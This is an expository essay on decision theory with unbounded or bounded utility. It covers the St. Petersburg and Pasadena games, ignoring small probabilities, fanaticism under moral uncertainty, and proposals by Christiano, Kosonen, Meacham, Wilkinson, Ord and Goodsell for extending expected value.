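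These are standard arguments for the finite sure-thing principle, and they don't require the number of possible results to be finite. Some philosophers reject them because they think rationality concerns only one moment at a time. Russell and Isaacs reply that this view undermines the finite principle just as much. That seems right, so the argument is strong against anyone who accepts expected utility theory for ordinary lotteries and wants to extend it to the St. Petersburg game.

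Their theorem says exactly which preferences satisfy the principle. It concerns lotteries with countably many outcomes, and assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The following conditions are then equivalent:

- Countable Independence: replacing each part of a countable mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse, and makes it better if at least one replacement is better. This is the Countable Sure Thing Principle restated for lotteries.
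- Every lottery is exactly as good as some outcome, if necessary an imaginary one that we add to the real ones.
- The ordinary independence axiom holds, and no infinite sequence of lotteries has each at least twice as good as the last, relative to a fixed baseline.
- Sequences of bounded real numbers can represent the preferences. The agent compares the expectations of the first numbers, and moves on to the next only to break a tie.

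The last condition comes from *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020), which allows the sequences to be infinitely long. It is slightly weaker than bounded utility. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Maggie prefers any increase in her chance of visiting the aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of visiting the park. Describing her preferences takes two bounded numbers rather than one. If we add the continuity axiom, which rules out such infinite differences in value, one bounded number is always enough. The weaker condition doesn't help an agent that wants its utility to grow in proportion to its payoff, because each number in the sequence must still be bounded.

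### Christiano's impossibility results

Dropping the theorem's completeness assumption, and so leaving some lotteries unranked, is not enough to avoid impossibility results. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano showed this in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. The first result there does not assume completeness, transitivity, or even that a utility function exists.

Let Z be a baseline outcome, and let X1, X2, X3 and so on be better and better outcomes. Suppose that an even chance of X1 or Z is better than Z, an even chance of X2 or Z is better than X1, an even chance of X3 or Z is better than X2, and so on without end. Now consider the lottery

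L = 1/2 Z + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X3 + …

Suppose we replace each outcome in L with the even chance that is better than it. The replacement for Z contributes X1 with probability 1/4, the replacement for X1 contributes X2 with probability 1/8, and so on. The replacements also contribute Z with total probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the new lottery is L again. If improving every part of a countable mixture improves the whole, then L is better than itself.

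Even if we give up that principle for infinite mixtures, a weaker one also leads to a contradiction when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. The weaker principle says that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. Suppose an agent ranks simple lotteries by expected payoff and faces payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27, and so on, the first pair amounts to a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, with expectation −1/3. Every later pair also has a negative expectation, so the whole lottery is worse than 0. But if we leave the 1 by itself and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81, and so on, every part has a positive expectation, so the lottery is also better than 0.

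Christiano's third result uses payoffs that exactly double, such as 1, −2, 4, −8, so that each pair of consecutive payoffs is as good as 0. If mixing lotteries that are each as good as 0 gives a lottery that is also as good as 0, then the whole lottery is as good as 0. But by the same reasoning, the part after the initial 1 is as good as 0, which makes the whole lottery better than 0, a contradiction.

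Christiano thinks that giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest way to avoid the contradictions, but admits that utilities depend on what someone prefers, so it is unclear whether a theorist can reject unbounded ones. Ignoring small probabilities violates even the finite version of the first principle. Adding infinite values to the number system does not remove any of the contradictions. For anyone committed to unbounded utilities, Christiano suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, which means giving up a lot. In a later addition, Christiano is more sympathetic to abandoning the principles about mixtures.

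An agent that follows only stochastic dominance can keep those principles, though a commenter on the post preferred to reject them and rely on dominance. If each part of one mixture dominates the corresponding part of another, the whole mixture does too, because a mixture's survival function is the weighted average of its parts' survival functions. The agent avoids the contradiction at an earlier step, because dominance doesn't rank an even chance of X2 or Z above a sure X1. Background uncertainty can create some rankings of this kind, but the payoffs eventually become too large for any given background. The results are therefore a problem for those who want to rank lotteries by unbounded expected value, but not for everyone whose payoffs are unbounded.

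### Who chooses the curve?

No feature of the outcomes determines whether c should be 100 or 10^30, or whether u should have this shape at all. The order of the payoffs doesn't determine either, because every increasing function preserves that order.

The value of the Pasadena game depends heavily on which bounded utility curve we choose. Our figure of 0.68 assumed a curve that treats gains and losses symmetrically. If utility has the same slope on both sides of zero but flattens out more slowly for losses, with a c of 10,000 for losses and still 100 for gains, the game is worth about 0.37. Rearranging the terms could produce any total, and choosing the curve gives us some of the same freedom to change the game's value.

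A defender can reply that outcomes alone never determined an agent's attitude to risk. Even for ordinary gambles, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives the utility curve from the agent's preferences, which can differ between reasonable people. This is a fair answer for someone who already has such preferences, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to evaluate the Pasadena game and hoped to learn how from decision theory.

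### Near the limits

With c = 100, a payoff of 10,000 has a utility of 0.9901, and no payoff has a utility above 1. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 10,000 to a 99% chance of any payoff, however large, and a 1% chance of nothing. Critics call this attitude timidity. The agent's attitude to losses is at least as troubling, since it would exchange a sure loss of 10,000 for a 99% chance of losing a trillion and a 1% chance of losing nothing. With a larger c, such choices arise only at higher stakes, but they still arise.

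The philosopher Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, objects that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs point out that this assumes the Snickers bar adds the same utility whatever else the future contains. McGee's example therefore works against an agent that adds up a separate utility for each period. It fails if the bounded function u applies to the total payoff of a whole life, because the life with the extra thousand years has the higher total, and the agent prefers it whenever those years start.

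Another example, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, is harder to answer. Their character Methuselah prefers a chance of enough extra years of life to a sure dollar, however small the chance, as long as it is above zero. No bounded utility function fits these preferences if the dollar has any utility, yet they sound coherent, and Russell and Isaacs concede that they seem fine. But Methuselah would also trade any finite lifespan for a St. Petersburg lottery over years of life, which brings back all the problems with information and advice. Russell and Isaacs admit that they do not know what to conclude.

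### How much value already exists

Suppose payoffs measure the total value in the world, and a positive amount W exists whatever the agent does. A gain of x then raises utility in proportion to x/(x + c + W), so the agent chooses as if the rest of the world were empty and c were larger by W. With c = 100, it values a St. Petersburg ticket at 6.6 in an empty world and at 19.4 when W is one million.

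If the total is a million below zero, the same agent would give up 39,000 for a ticket. Its utility is already so close to the lower limit that losing another 39,000 barely reduces it, and the ticket has about a 1 in 500,000 chance of lifting the total above zero. A bound therefore does not guarantee caution, because any increasing utility function with a lower limit must flatten out as payoffs fall, and an agent in that region will seek risks.

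Choosing a different bounded utility function would not make existing value irrelevant. The only continuous, increasing utility functions that keep choices the same when we add a constant to every payoff are linear and exponential, and none of these is bounded both above and below. An agent with bounded utility therefore has to take value in distant galaxies into account, even if it knows exactly how much there is. An agent that follows only stochastic dominance also has to take that value into account, but only because it is uncertain how much there is.

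Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that the moral importance of a person's well-being should not depend on who else exists. A defender of bounded utility can agree, by holding that value adds up across people without limit and that u describes only the agent's attitude to risk.

That separation creates its own problem. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) shows that bounded theories combined with additive value sometimes recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose we can either give 1,000 people 1 each for certain, or toss a single coin that gives all of them either 3 each or nothing. If we judge each person's prospects with c = 100, the toss is better for every one of them, at 0.0146 against 0.0099. But if we apply the same function to the total, the sure thing wins, at 0.91 against 0.48. One could defend choosing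 the sure thing by saying that it is worse for everyone to lose together than for the same number to lose separately, but then the agent cares about something besides how good each person's prospects are.

Baker also considers agents who are unsure which moral theory is true and who maximise expected value across theories on a common scale. Bounding the value that some theories assign does not help these agents if they have any credence in an unbounded theory, because that theory can still outweigh the others in the calculation. They would have to bound the common scale itself, which Baker treats as a separate proposal.

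### Rebuilding Savage's system without the bound

Defenders of bounded utility often reply that these objections start by assuming an unbounded utility function, when a utility function only summarizes an agent's preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee that expected utility represents those preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes. For other lotteries, an unbounded function may not represent them, and axioms strong enough to ensure that a utility function represents preferences over all lotteries, such as Savage's, also require it to be bounded. On this view, the agent's preferences don't justify using an unbounded function for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

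This answer assumes that a utility function must cover every lottery one can describe. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gave axioms for a restricted collection of lotteries, all with finite expected utility. The collection can include lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, and utility can still be unbounded. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (1986) removed the bound in Savage's framework by no longer requiring a complete ranking of acts.

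Wakker thinks that Toulet's version left many problems open, but agrees that the fault in Savage's axioms is completeness, the demand that the agent rank every act. Wakker's system drops completeness and keeps the other six postulates. Its main addition is a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, if one act is better than another, it must remain better when we cut off its best outcomes at a high enough level, or the other act's worst outcomes at a low enough one. This restricts the theory to acts with finite expected utility, which includes the normal distribution but not the St. Petersburg game. Wakker knew of no sensible way to rank all the excluded acts.

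The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* tries to admit more acts. Its system starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds others as limits of these. It gives the St. Petersburg game infinite utility, so the game ties with the Petrograd game, even though the Petrograd game always pays 1 more. The system excludes the Pasadena game, and one commenter objected that people can give such games some credence and have preferences about them. The post's proponent replied that every system excludes something, and that Savage's excludes more.

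The reply is fair as a defence of the axioms. An agent whose options all have finite expectations can satisfy Wakker's axioms with an unbounded utility function, so Savage's theorem does not prove that a rational agent must have bounded utility. But the agent must be sure that the expectations are finite. If it has even a little credence in a heavy-tailed model such as Wilkinson's, every option's total payoff may lack a finite expectation, and Wakker's system would then rank none of them.

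Restricting the theory to lotteries with finitely many outcomes has a similar problem. Christiano imagines someone who might face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. That person's parents, when choosing how to raise them, would face a lottery with infinitely many outcomes.

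## Truncating probabilities, tails or payoffs

Wakker's axioms leave the St. Petersburg game out of the theory. Truncation keeps it in but alters it first, so that what remains has a finite expectation. Three quite different procedures go by this name:

- Dropping rare outcomes: find the probability of each payoff, delete every payoff whose probability is below a threshold t, scale up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, and take the expectation.
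- Cutting tails: order the payoffs from worst to best, remove a probability of t from each end (splitting a payoff's probability if necessary), scale up the rest, and take the expectation.
- Capping payoffs: choose a cap M, count every payoff above M as M and every payoff below −M as −M, and take the expectation with the original probabilities.

With a threshold of 2^−n, dropping rare outcomes leaves the first n outcomes of the St. Petersburg game, so the ticket is worth n. Scaling up the remaining probabilities adds almost nothing. Cutting tails gives almost the same price. Capping payoffs at 2^n gives n + 1, the capped mean used earlier to test for second-order dominance. For example, the ticket is worth 20 with a threshold of 2^−20, about one in a million, and 21 with a cap of 2^20.

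Kosonen also describes a cap that depends on the lottery. It is the highest payoff that the agent has at least probability t of reaching or exceeding, with a similar limit for losses. With t = 2^−20, this quantile cap is 2^21 for the St. Petersburg game, and the ticket is worth 22.

### The case for ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who posed the game, also suggested this solution, writing that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

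An everyday choice shows the appeal of ignoring tiny probabilities. Suppose someone is choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to the first passes some diplomatic buildings. Taking that road slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. Martin Smith points out in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that this possibility could easily outweigh distance and prices in an expected utility calculation. Ignoring it saves effort, but Smith thinks the main reason to ignore it is that considering it leads to the wrong decision.

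The philosopher Bradley Monton holds that rational agents must ignore very small probabilities. Bounding utility would also stop tiny chances of huge payoffs from determining what an agent should choose, but Monton objects, as Baker does, that a bound on moral value makes one person's importance depend on who else exists. Ignoring small probabilities avoids that objection.

Nicholas Smith thinks that ignoring very small probabilities is permissible but not required. The threshold for ignoring them can vary with the situation, and it might not apply to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. One attraction of this view is that it gives the Pasadena game a definite value. With a threshold of 2^−20, the game's first 20 terms remain and sum to about 0.67. Lower thresholds bring the total closer to ln 2.

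Proposals differ on how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet used the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton is willing to ignore the chance of 50 tails in a row, but thinks the threshold is up to each individual.

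The table shows their thresholds applied to the St. Petersburg game, where rare outcomes are dropped, and to the Pareto lottery with exponent 0.5 and minimum payoff 1, where tails are cut.

| Threshold | St. Petersburg ticket | Pareto lottery, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 13 | about 10,000 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 17 | about 145,000 |
| 2^−20 | 20 | about 1 million |
| Monton: about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | about 2 quadrillion |

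Halving the threshold adds only 1 to the St. Petersburg price, but it roughly doubles the value of the Pareto lottery, which is approximately the reciprocal of the threshold. The Pareto lottery has the same tail exponent as Wilkinson's model of the distant future, so a subjective choice of threshold almost entirely determines the value of lotteries like that one.

### How finely to divide the outcomes

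An agent that ignores every outcome with a probability below some threshold may end up ignoring all of the outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* describes a game from Pruss (2022) in which the payoff is a whole number drawn at random from −1 up to some large N. If N is 998, the expected payoff is 498.5 and the game is clearly worth playing. But each payoff has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so an agent with a threshold of 1 in 100 would ignore them all.

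Lowering the threshold until some payoff survives doesn't work for a continuous distribution such as the Cauchy, where every single payoff has probability zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, suggests merging neighbouring payoffs into groups that are probable enough to keep. This works for Pruss's game. In the St. Petersburg game, however, the payoffs above a million have a combined probability of 1 in 524,288, so as a group they survive a threshold of one in a million, and their average is infinite. We could remove the end of the tail only by leaving it as a remainder too improbable to form a group, which amounts to cutting the tail.

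Dividing outcomes more finely also brings back the Pasadena game's original problem. Suppose that whenever the first heads comes on an even toss k, the player also draws one of 2^k tokens, each worth a different but negligible amount. This splits each loss into 2^k outcomes, which fall below the threshold much sooner than the gains do. With a threshold of 2^−20, we count losses only up to toss 10 but gains up to toss 19, so the game is worth about 0.99 instead of 0.67. As the threshold falls, the value approaches 1.5 ln 2, the same total as when we rearranged the series to take two gains for each loss.

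### Favouring a dominated option

Kosonen has a simple example of a worse failure. The threshold is 3%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. Each option pays nothing with probability 0.49, and otherwise as follows:

| Option | Probability of 10 | Probability of 100 | Value after dropping the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 × 10 / 0.99 = 5.05 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 × 10 / 0.98 = 5.00 |

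B first-order dominates A, but the rule ranks A above B. Moving one percentage point of probability from 10 to 100 is an improvement, but the rule leaves out the outcome of 100.

Some defenders use the dropped outcomes to break ties. This ranks a tiny chance of a million above nothing, but it doesn't help with A and B, which are not tied. Monton proposes adding dominance as a separate requirement. The agent then prefers B to A, but also prefers A to a sure 5.02 and a sure 5.02 to B, so the preferences are cyclic.

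Ignoring rare states of the world instead of rare payoffs leads to a similar circle of preferences. Kosonen imagines a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%. Option A pays 1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays 10, and C pays 1,000 on 1 and 1 otherwise. We treat two numbers as separate states only if at least one of the options being compared pays differently on them.

When the agent compares A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, so the agent counts it and prefers A by 20 to 10. When it compares B and C, number 1 is a separate state, which the agent ignores, so it prefers B by 10 to 1. When it compares C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states with a probability of 1% each. The agent ignores both and prefers C by 1 to 0. Comparing all three options at once avoids this cycle, but offering C then changes the agent's choice between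 A and B.

*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore must either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or produce cyclic preferences.

### Cutting tails and capping payoffs

Cutting the same share t of probability from each tail of every lottery cannot rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it. Each lottery's value is then the average of its quantiles between t and 1 − t, and the dominating option's quantiles are at least as high throughout that range. The quantile cap has the same advantage. In Kosonen's example, both methods value A and B equally, at about 5.1.

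Kosonen breaks such ties by ordinary expectation, which gives the right answer there. But suppose we double every St. Petersburg prize from toss 30 onwards. With a threshold of 2^−20, the new game ties with the old one, and expectation doesn't break the tie because it is infinite for both. It would be better to break ties by dominance. This cannot create a cycle of preferences for these two methods, because dominance never contradicts the values they assign.

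A fixed cap has a more obvious form of the same problem. With a cap of one million, a sure million and a sure billion are equally good. Letting value rise slowly above the cap would fix this, but that amounts to using a bounded utility function.

The quantile cap distinguishes a sure million from a sure billion, but it ignores some losses that it shouldn't. Take a threshold of 2%, and compare these options from Kosonen:

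- a 98% chance of 1, and otherwise nothing
- a 99% chance of 1, and otherwise a loss of one million

The rule ignores the loss, so it values the second option at 0.99 and the first at 0.98. It would prefer the second even if the loss were a trillion. Cutting 1% from each tail gives the same ranking. A fixed cap of 1,000 does not, because the loss still contributes −10 to the second option's expected value.

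The same agent would refuse a coin toss between winning 1 and losing a million, so the problem is more than an unlucky choice of threshold. The second option is a 2% chance of facing that toss and otherwise a sure 1. The first option is the same, except that it gives nothing in place of the toss. The agent's preference therefore reverses when the choice is part of a larger lottery, which violates the independence axiom and makes money pumps possible. Kosonen adds that the agent would commit in advance to taking the toss, which seems irrational even if nobody exploits it.

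The agent's choice can also depend on whether a payoff is its total or the change from what it would otherwise have. Suppose an option gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01, and the alternative is a sure gain of 1. Under a quantile cap on totals with a threshold of 2%, an agent that starts with nothing ignores the loss and takes the risk. An agent that starts with 2,000 counts the loss, because it is certain to have at least 1,000 left, and refuses the risk. Oddly, having more money makes the agent more careful about the same loss.

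Applying the cap to changes removes this oddity but brings back violations of dominance. Kosonen infers this from a more general result of Wilkinson's, and a simple example also shows it. Suppose an agent that does nothing receives 1,000 if a random number from 1 to 100 is 1, and nothing otherwise. Option X gives up the 1,000 but gains 1 on numbers 2 and 3. Option Y keeps the 1,000 and gains 1 on number 2 only. With a threshold of 2%, X's gain counts but its loss doesn't, so X is worth 0.02. Y's gain doesn't count, so Y is worth 0 and the rule prefers X. But Y's total payoff dominates X's, because each has a 2% chance of being at least 1 and only Y's can be 1,000.

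### Trimming moral theories

When an agent maximizes expected value across moral theories, a theory in which they have very little credence can also determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats each theory as a voter weighted by the agent's credence in it, and trims the most extreme votes.

In their example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. There is one person in the right-hand room, and a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the left room has a value of −1 and the right −2. It has 1% credence in a theory with absolute duties, under which the values are −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the 1% theory determines the choice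 and the robot enters the right room. If the robot first trims up to 10% of credence from each end of the range of values, the 1% theory is excluded and the robot enters the left room.

Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking of the actions, overriding the original theories. They prove that the ordinary average is k-fanatical for every k, however small. A mean trimmed by k is fanatical at every level above k, but not at k or below. The median is not fanatical at any level below one half.

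Trimming 10% therefore still lets a theory with 11% credence determine the decision by itself if its stakes are high enough. The median prevents this, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one theory has more than half the credence, the stakes in the other theories make no difference, however high they are.

Their trimmed mean has another flaw, which they don't discuss. It removes whole theories, so the amount it trims varies from one action to another. Suppose three theories have credences of 8%, 4% and 88%, and assign one action values of −10, −9 and 0. Trimming up to 10% from each end removes the first theory and leaves an average of −0.39. A second action gets −8 from the first theory and the same values as before from the other two. The 4% theory now gives the lowest value, so trimming removes it instead, and the average falls to −0.67. The method therefore ranks the first action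 higher, although no theory does. Splitting a theory's credence to trim exactly 10% from each end would solve this.

### When small risks add up

Suppose someone with Buffon's threshold takes a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every day for some trivial convenience. Each day's risk is small enough to ignore, but over 20,000 days, or about 55 years, the chance of dying from it is 63%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes the point with seatbelts, which make little difference on any one journey but a lot over a lifetime.

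Risks also add up across people. If an action gives each of ten million people a one-in-two-million chance of dying, it will almost certainly kill someone, and the expected number of deaths is five. An agent that considers each person's prospects separately and ignores probabilities below one in a million will see no harm in it. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must give up the principle that an option is better overall if it gives each person better prospects.

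Monton and Nicholas Smith answer a related objection by proposing that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This handles the seatbelt case, but it raises the question of which choices are similar enough. If the group is large enough, the combined probability of almost any improbable outcome exceeds the threshold, including outcomes the rule was supposed to dismiss.

Treating small risks as zero causes problems even in a single choice. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that an agent who excludes unlikely states becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent would pay nothing to reduce a risk of death from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion. The agent would also refuse any bet on an excluded state, however good the odds.

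### Other reasons to ignore a possibility

Martin Smith avoids a probability threshold and lets agents ignore abnormal states, which are those that would need much more explanation than their absence. A clean radon test might make a high level abnormal, but knowing that building materials release little radon on average does not. This handles Pruss's game well, since no number would need more explanation than any other. But a fair coin that lands tails 20 times in a row arguably needs no special explanation either, in which case the St. Petersburg game keeps its infinite expectation.

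Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* instead argues that our evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. For speculative models of the distant future, I think this is more persuasive than a fixed threshold, although coarse evidence does not obviously support zero over some other tiny number. The argument gives no reason to truncate the St. Petersburg game, because anyone who knows that the coin is fair knows the exact probability of 30 tails in a row.

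## Extending expected value so that risk neutrality survives

Bounding utility and truncating lotteries both change how an agent ranks ordinary gambles with finite expectations. Wilkinson, Ord and others prefer to keep those rankings. They count every payoff in full, however large, and look for extra principles that apply only where the expectation is infinite or undefined.

The appeal of risk neutrality is easiest to see when payoffs measure lives. *Unbounded Utility* (Goodsell 2023) adapts an example of Vann McGee's in which a coin toss decides between two possible worlds. One contains a single person. In the other, a huge number of people are born, and either all of them live happily or 99% die painlessly as babies. The agent must choose between giving the lone person a chocolate bar and saving the babies. If utility is bounded and the population is large enough, the extra lives add almost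 nothing, so the agent should give the chocolate bar, whereas an agent that adds up lives without a limit saves the babies.

### Expected differences

Under Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008), the agent first subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in each state of the world, then takes the expectation of the difference. The Petrograd game pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin lands, so the expected difference is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and Petrograd is better. Altadena beats Pasadena by 1 in the same way.

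The method also cancels any background payoff that the options share. Suppose one option yields X, another yields Y, and the agent receives the same Cauchy-distributed payoff Z either way. Neither total has an expectation, but (X + Z) − (Y + Z) = X − Y, so the agent can rank the options by the expectations of X and Y.

Relative expectation never contradicts first-order dominance. If we cap all payoffs at ±n, the dominating lottery's mean is at least as high as the other's, and the gap between the means never shrinks as n grows. When the expected difference exists, the gap converges to it. By the same argument, the expected difference between two lotteries with the same distribution is 0 whenever it exists.

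But the expected difference often doesn't exist. If the Altadena and Pasadena games are played with separate coins, the difference between them has infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so the theory no longer ranks Altadena higher. It also doesn't rank two St. Petersburg tickets on separate coins as equally good. Nor can it compare the Pasadena game with a sure 0, since the difference is just the Pasadena game, which has no expected value.

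Meacham adds that the theory does not apply when the choice affects how likely the states are. Suppose someone can bet either 1 or 2 on tails, and a friend will secretly replace the fair coin with one that has a 2/3 chance of tails if the stake is 2. Ordinary expected value theory still applies and recommends the larger bet, which has an expected value of 2/3, compared with 0 for the smaller one.

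### Sorting the payoffs first

Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory ignores the states and matches the two lotteries by quantile: median with median, 99th percentile with 99th percentile, and so on. The basic comparison is

D(A, B) = ∫₀¹ (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)) du,

where Q_A(u) is the u-quantile of A. Only the distributions matter, so Altadena beats Pasadena by 1 whichever coins they use, and lotteries with the same distribution always tie. If A dominates B, its quantiles are never lower and sometimes higher, so D is positive.

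D also equals the signed area between the two survival functions. Unlike dominance, it allows a better chance of reaching some levels to make up for a worse chance of reaching others. When two simple payoffs are added to the same independent background, D is the difference between their expectations, however narrow the background is. Tarsney's rule gives the same ranking only if the background is wide enough.

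It seems odd that an agent with a St. Petersburg ticket must refuse to go double or nothing on another fair coin, since the agent would be indifferent to the same bet once it knew what the ticket paid. The bet turns the ticket into a lottery that pays 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. This is the St. Petersburg distribution with the prize of 2 replaced by 0, so it is worse by 1. Dominance also rules out the bet. Meacham accepts the result for much the same reason as Tarsney, which is that intuitions from finite cases need not carry over to infinite ones.

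### Limits of truncated sums

D is undefined when the Pasadena game is compared with a sure 0. To rank such pairs, Meacham borrows from Kenny Easwaran, who made two proposals. One is the weak expectation of a lottery, which is the number that the average of many independent plays is almost certain to be close to. For the Pasadena game it is ln 2. The Cauchy distribution has no weak expectation, because averaging doesn't make it any narrower. Wilkinson's Aquila game has none either, because the average of 100 plays is about 100 times as spread out as a single play.

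Easwaran's later proposal, the principal value, drops all payoffs beyond ±n, takes the expectation of the rest, and lets n grow. With a cut-off of 10, the Pasadena game keeps five terms:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 0.78.

A cut-off of 1,000 keeps 13 terms and gives 0.73. As the cut-off rises, the value again approaches ln 2, about 0.69. Splitting each loss into many nearly equal losses doesn't change this limit, although it did change the game's value for an agent that dropped improbable outcomes.

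But adding a constant to every payoff can destroy a principal value. Suppose a symmetrical St. Petersburg game pays 2^k or −2^k, each with probability 2^−(k+1). Its truncated expectation is 0 at every cut-off. If 1 is added to each payoff, a cut-off of exactly 2^k keeps the loss of 2^k − 1 but drops the gain of 2^k + 1, which lowers the truncated expectation from about 1 to about 1/2. This happens at every power of 2, so the truncated expectations don't converge. Easwaran therefore requires "stable tails", which excludes such games. When two lotteries have finite principal values and one dominates the other, the dominating lottery always has the higher value. But Petrograd and St. Petersburg both have infinite principal values and tie, which violates dominance.

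Meacham's full theory avoids that tie by applying the principal-value limit to the matched differences. If there is no limit, one gamble still ranks above another when the truncated differences eventually stay above 0. This covers a version of the Pasadena game with signs chosen so that the running total stays between 1 and 2 without converging. But the theory requires stable tails, which an alternating St. Petersburg game (paying −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on with the usual probabilities) lacks. The theory therefore can't rank that game against any sure payoff, even a loss of a billion.

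### Wilkinson's repair

Wilkinson proposes Invariant Value Theory to handle the Aquila game, which has a tail exponent of 1/2. The theory cuts a share ε of probability from each end of a lottery, adds up the remaining probability-weighted payoffs, and lets ε shrink to 0. The Aquila game is symmetric, so the two sides cancel at every ε and its value is 0. The strengthened version compares two options by applying the same limit to the difference between their quantiles. It therefore respects dominance and treats lotteries with the same distribution alike.

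This extension sensibly ranks options that expected value cannot. If the distant future is an identical Aquila game either way, saving a life today is better than not saving it. Making good futures more likely and bad ones less likely is an improvement. Raising the chance that humanity survives makes no difference if good and bad futures are equally likely, and is better if good ones are more likely.

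One could object that cutting equal shares from both ends is arbitrary, since we could instead approach the top twice as fast as the bottom. Wilkinson replies that only cutting equal shares always gives the value v to a lottery that is symmetric around v. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who is already risk-neutral.

A more serious problem is that the theory violates the independence axiom. Suppose that for large t, lottery A has a chance of 0.4/√t of gaining more than t and 0.3/√t of losing more than t. Lottery B has a chance of 0.3/√t of gaining more than t, and no large losses. If the chance of a gain above t is c/√t, the quantile with probability u above it is c²/u², so the gains that remain after the cut contribute about c²/ε. The results are:

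| Lottery | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16/ε | 0.09/ε | 0.07/ε |
| B | 0.09/ε | 0 | 0.09/ε |
| Even chance of A or B | 0.1225/ε | 0.0225/ε | 0.10/ε |

B is better than A, but a coin toss between them is better than B. Wilkinson acknowledges that independence fails, and replies that any theory that satisfies it must violate one of several other plausible conditions. Still, these tails have the same exponent as the Aquila game's, so the failure arises in the kind of case the theory is meant for.

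### Infinite numbers as expectations

Ord uses hyperreal numbers to distinguish between lotteries with infinite values. A hyperreal number is, roughly, an endless sequence of real numbers, and two sequences count as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, where a free ultrafilter determines which sets are large. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number, written ω. To find an expectation, we add up the contributions of all payoffs up to 1, up to 2, up to 3, and so on, and treat the sequence of totals as a single number. For the St. Petersburg game, the totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, which is log₂ ω, rounded down. A half chance of playing the game is worth half as much, and the Cauchy distribution is worth 0.

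The order of summation matters here too. Summing the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω, which is vastly larger than the value from summing payoff by payoff. If we always sum by payoff, lotteries with the same distribution get the same value. But the choice of ultrafilter can still affect a ranking, and Ord treats a comparison as settled only if the result is the same under every ultrafilter.

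By that standard, the method doesn't settle whether Petrograd is better than St. Petersburg, even though Petrograd always pays 1 more. If we count payoffs up to 9, Petrograd leads by 3.875 to 3. If we count only payoffs up to 8, it trails by 2.75 to 3, because its payoff of 9 is excluded. The same reversal occurs at every power of 2, and some ultrafilters count the powers of 2 as a large set. On those, St. Petersburg comes out infinitesimally better. Ord does not discuss this case. Capping payoffs at the cut-off, instead of dropping those above it, would solve the problem.

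### Which principles fit together

Goodsell uses exactly that kind of cap, in a chapter called "Decision Theory Unbound", but starts from principles instead of a method of adding up. The main ones are:

- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- The sure-thing principle holds, and with it independence.
- Utility is unbounded.
- A dominating lottery is better.

Goodsell proves that these are consistent. Accepting them requires rejecting the Countable Sure Thing Principle, on which Russell and Isaacs base their argument against unbounded utility.

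The proof starts by ranking A at least as high as B if, for every cap above some level, A's capped mean is at least as high as B's. The capped mean of a mixture is the average of the capped means of its parts, so the ranking satisfies independence. Capping also preserves dominance, and a high enough cap has no effect on a lottery with finitely many outcomes. Some pairs remain unranked, such as the alternating St. Petersburg game and a sure −1/2. An ultrafilter can extend the ranking to all pairs, but nobody can write one down, so the proof shows that a complete ranking exists without providing one that an agent could use.

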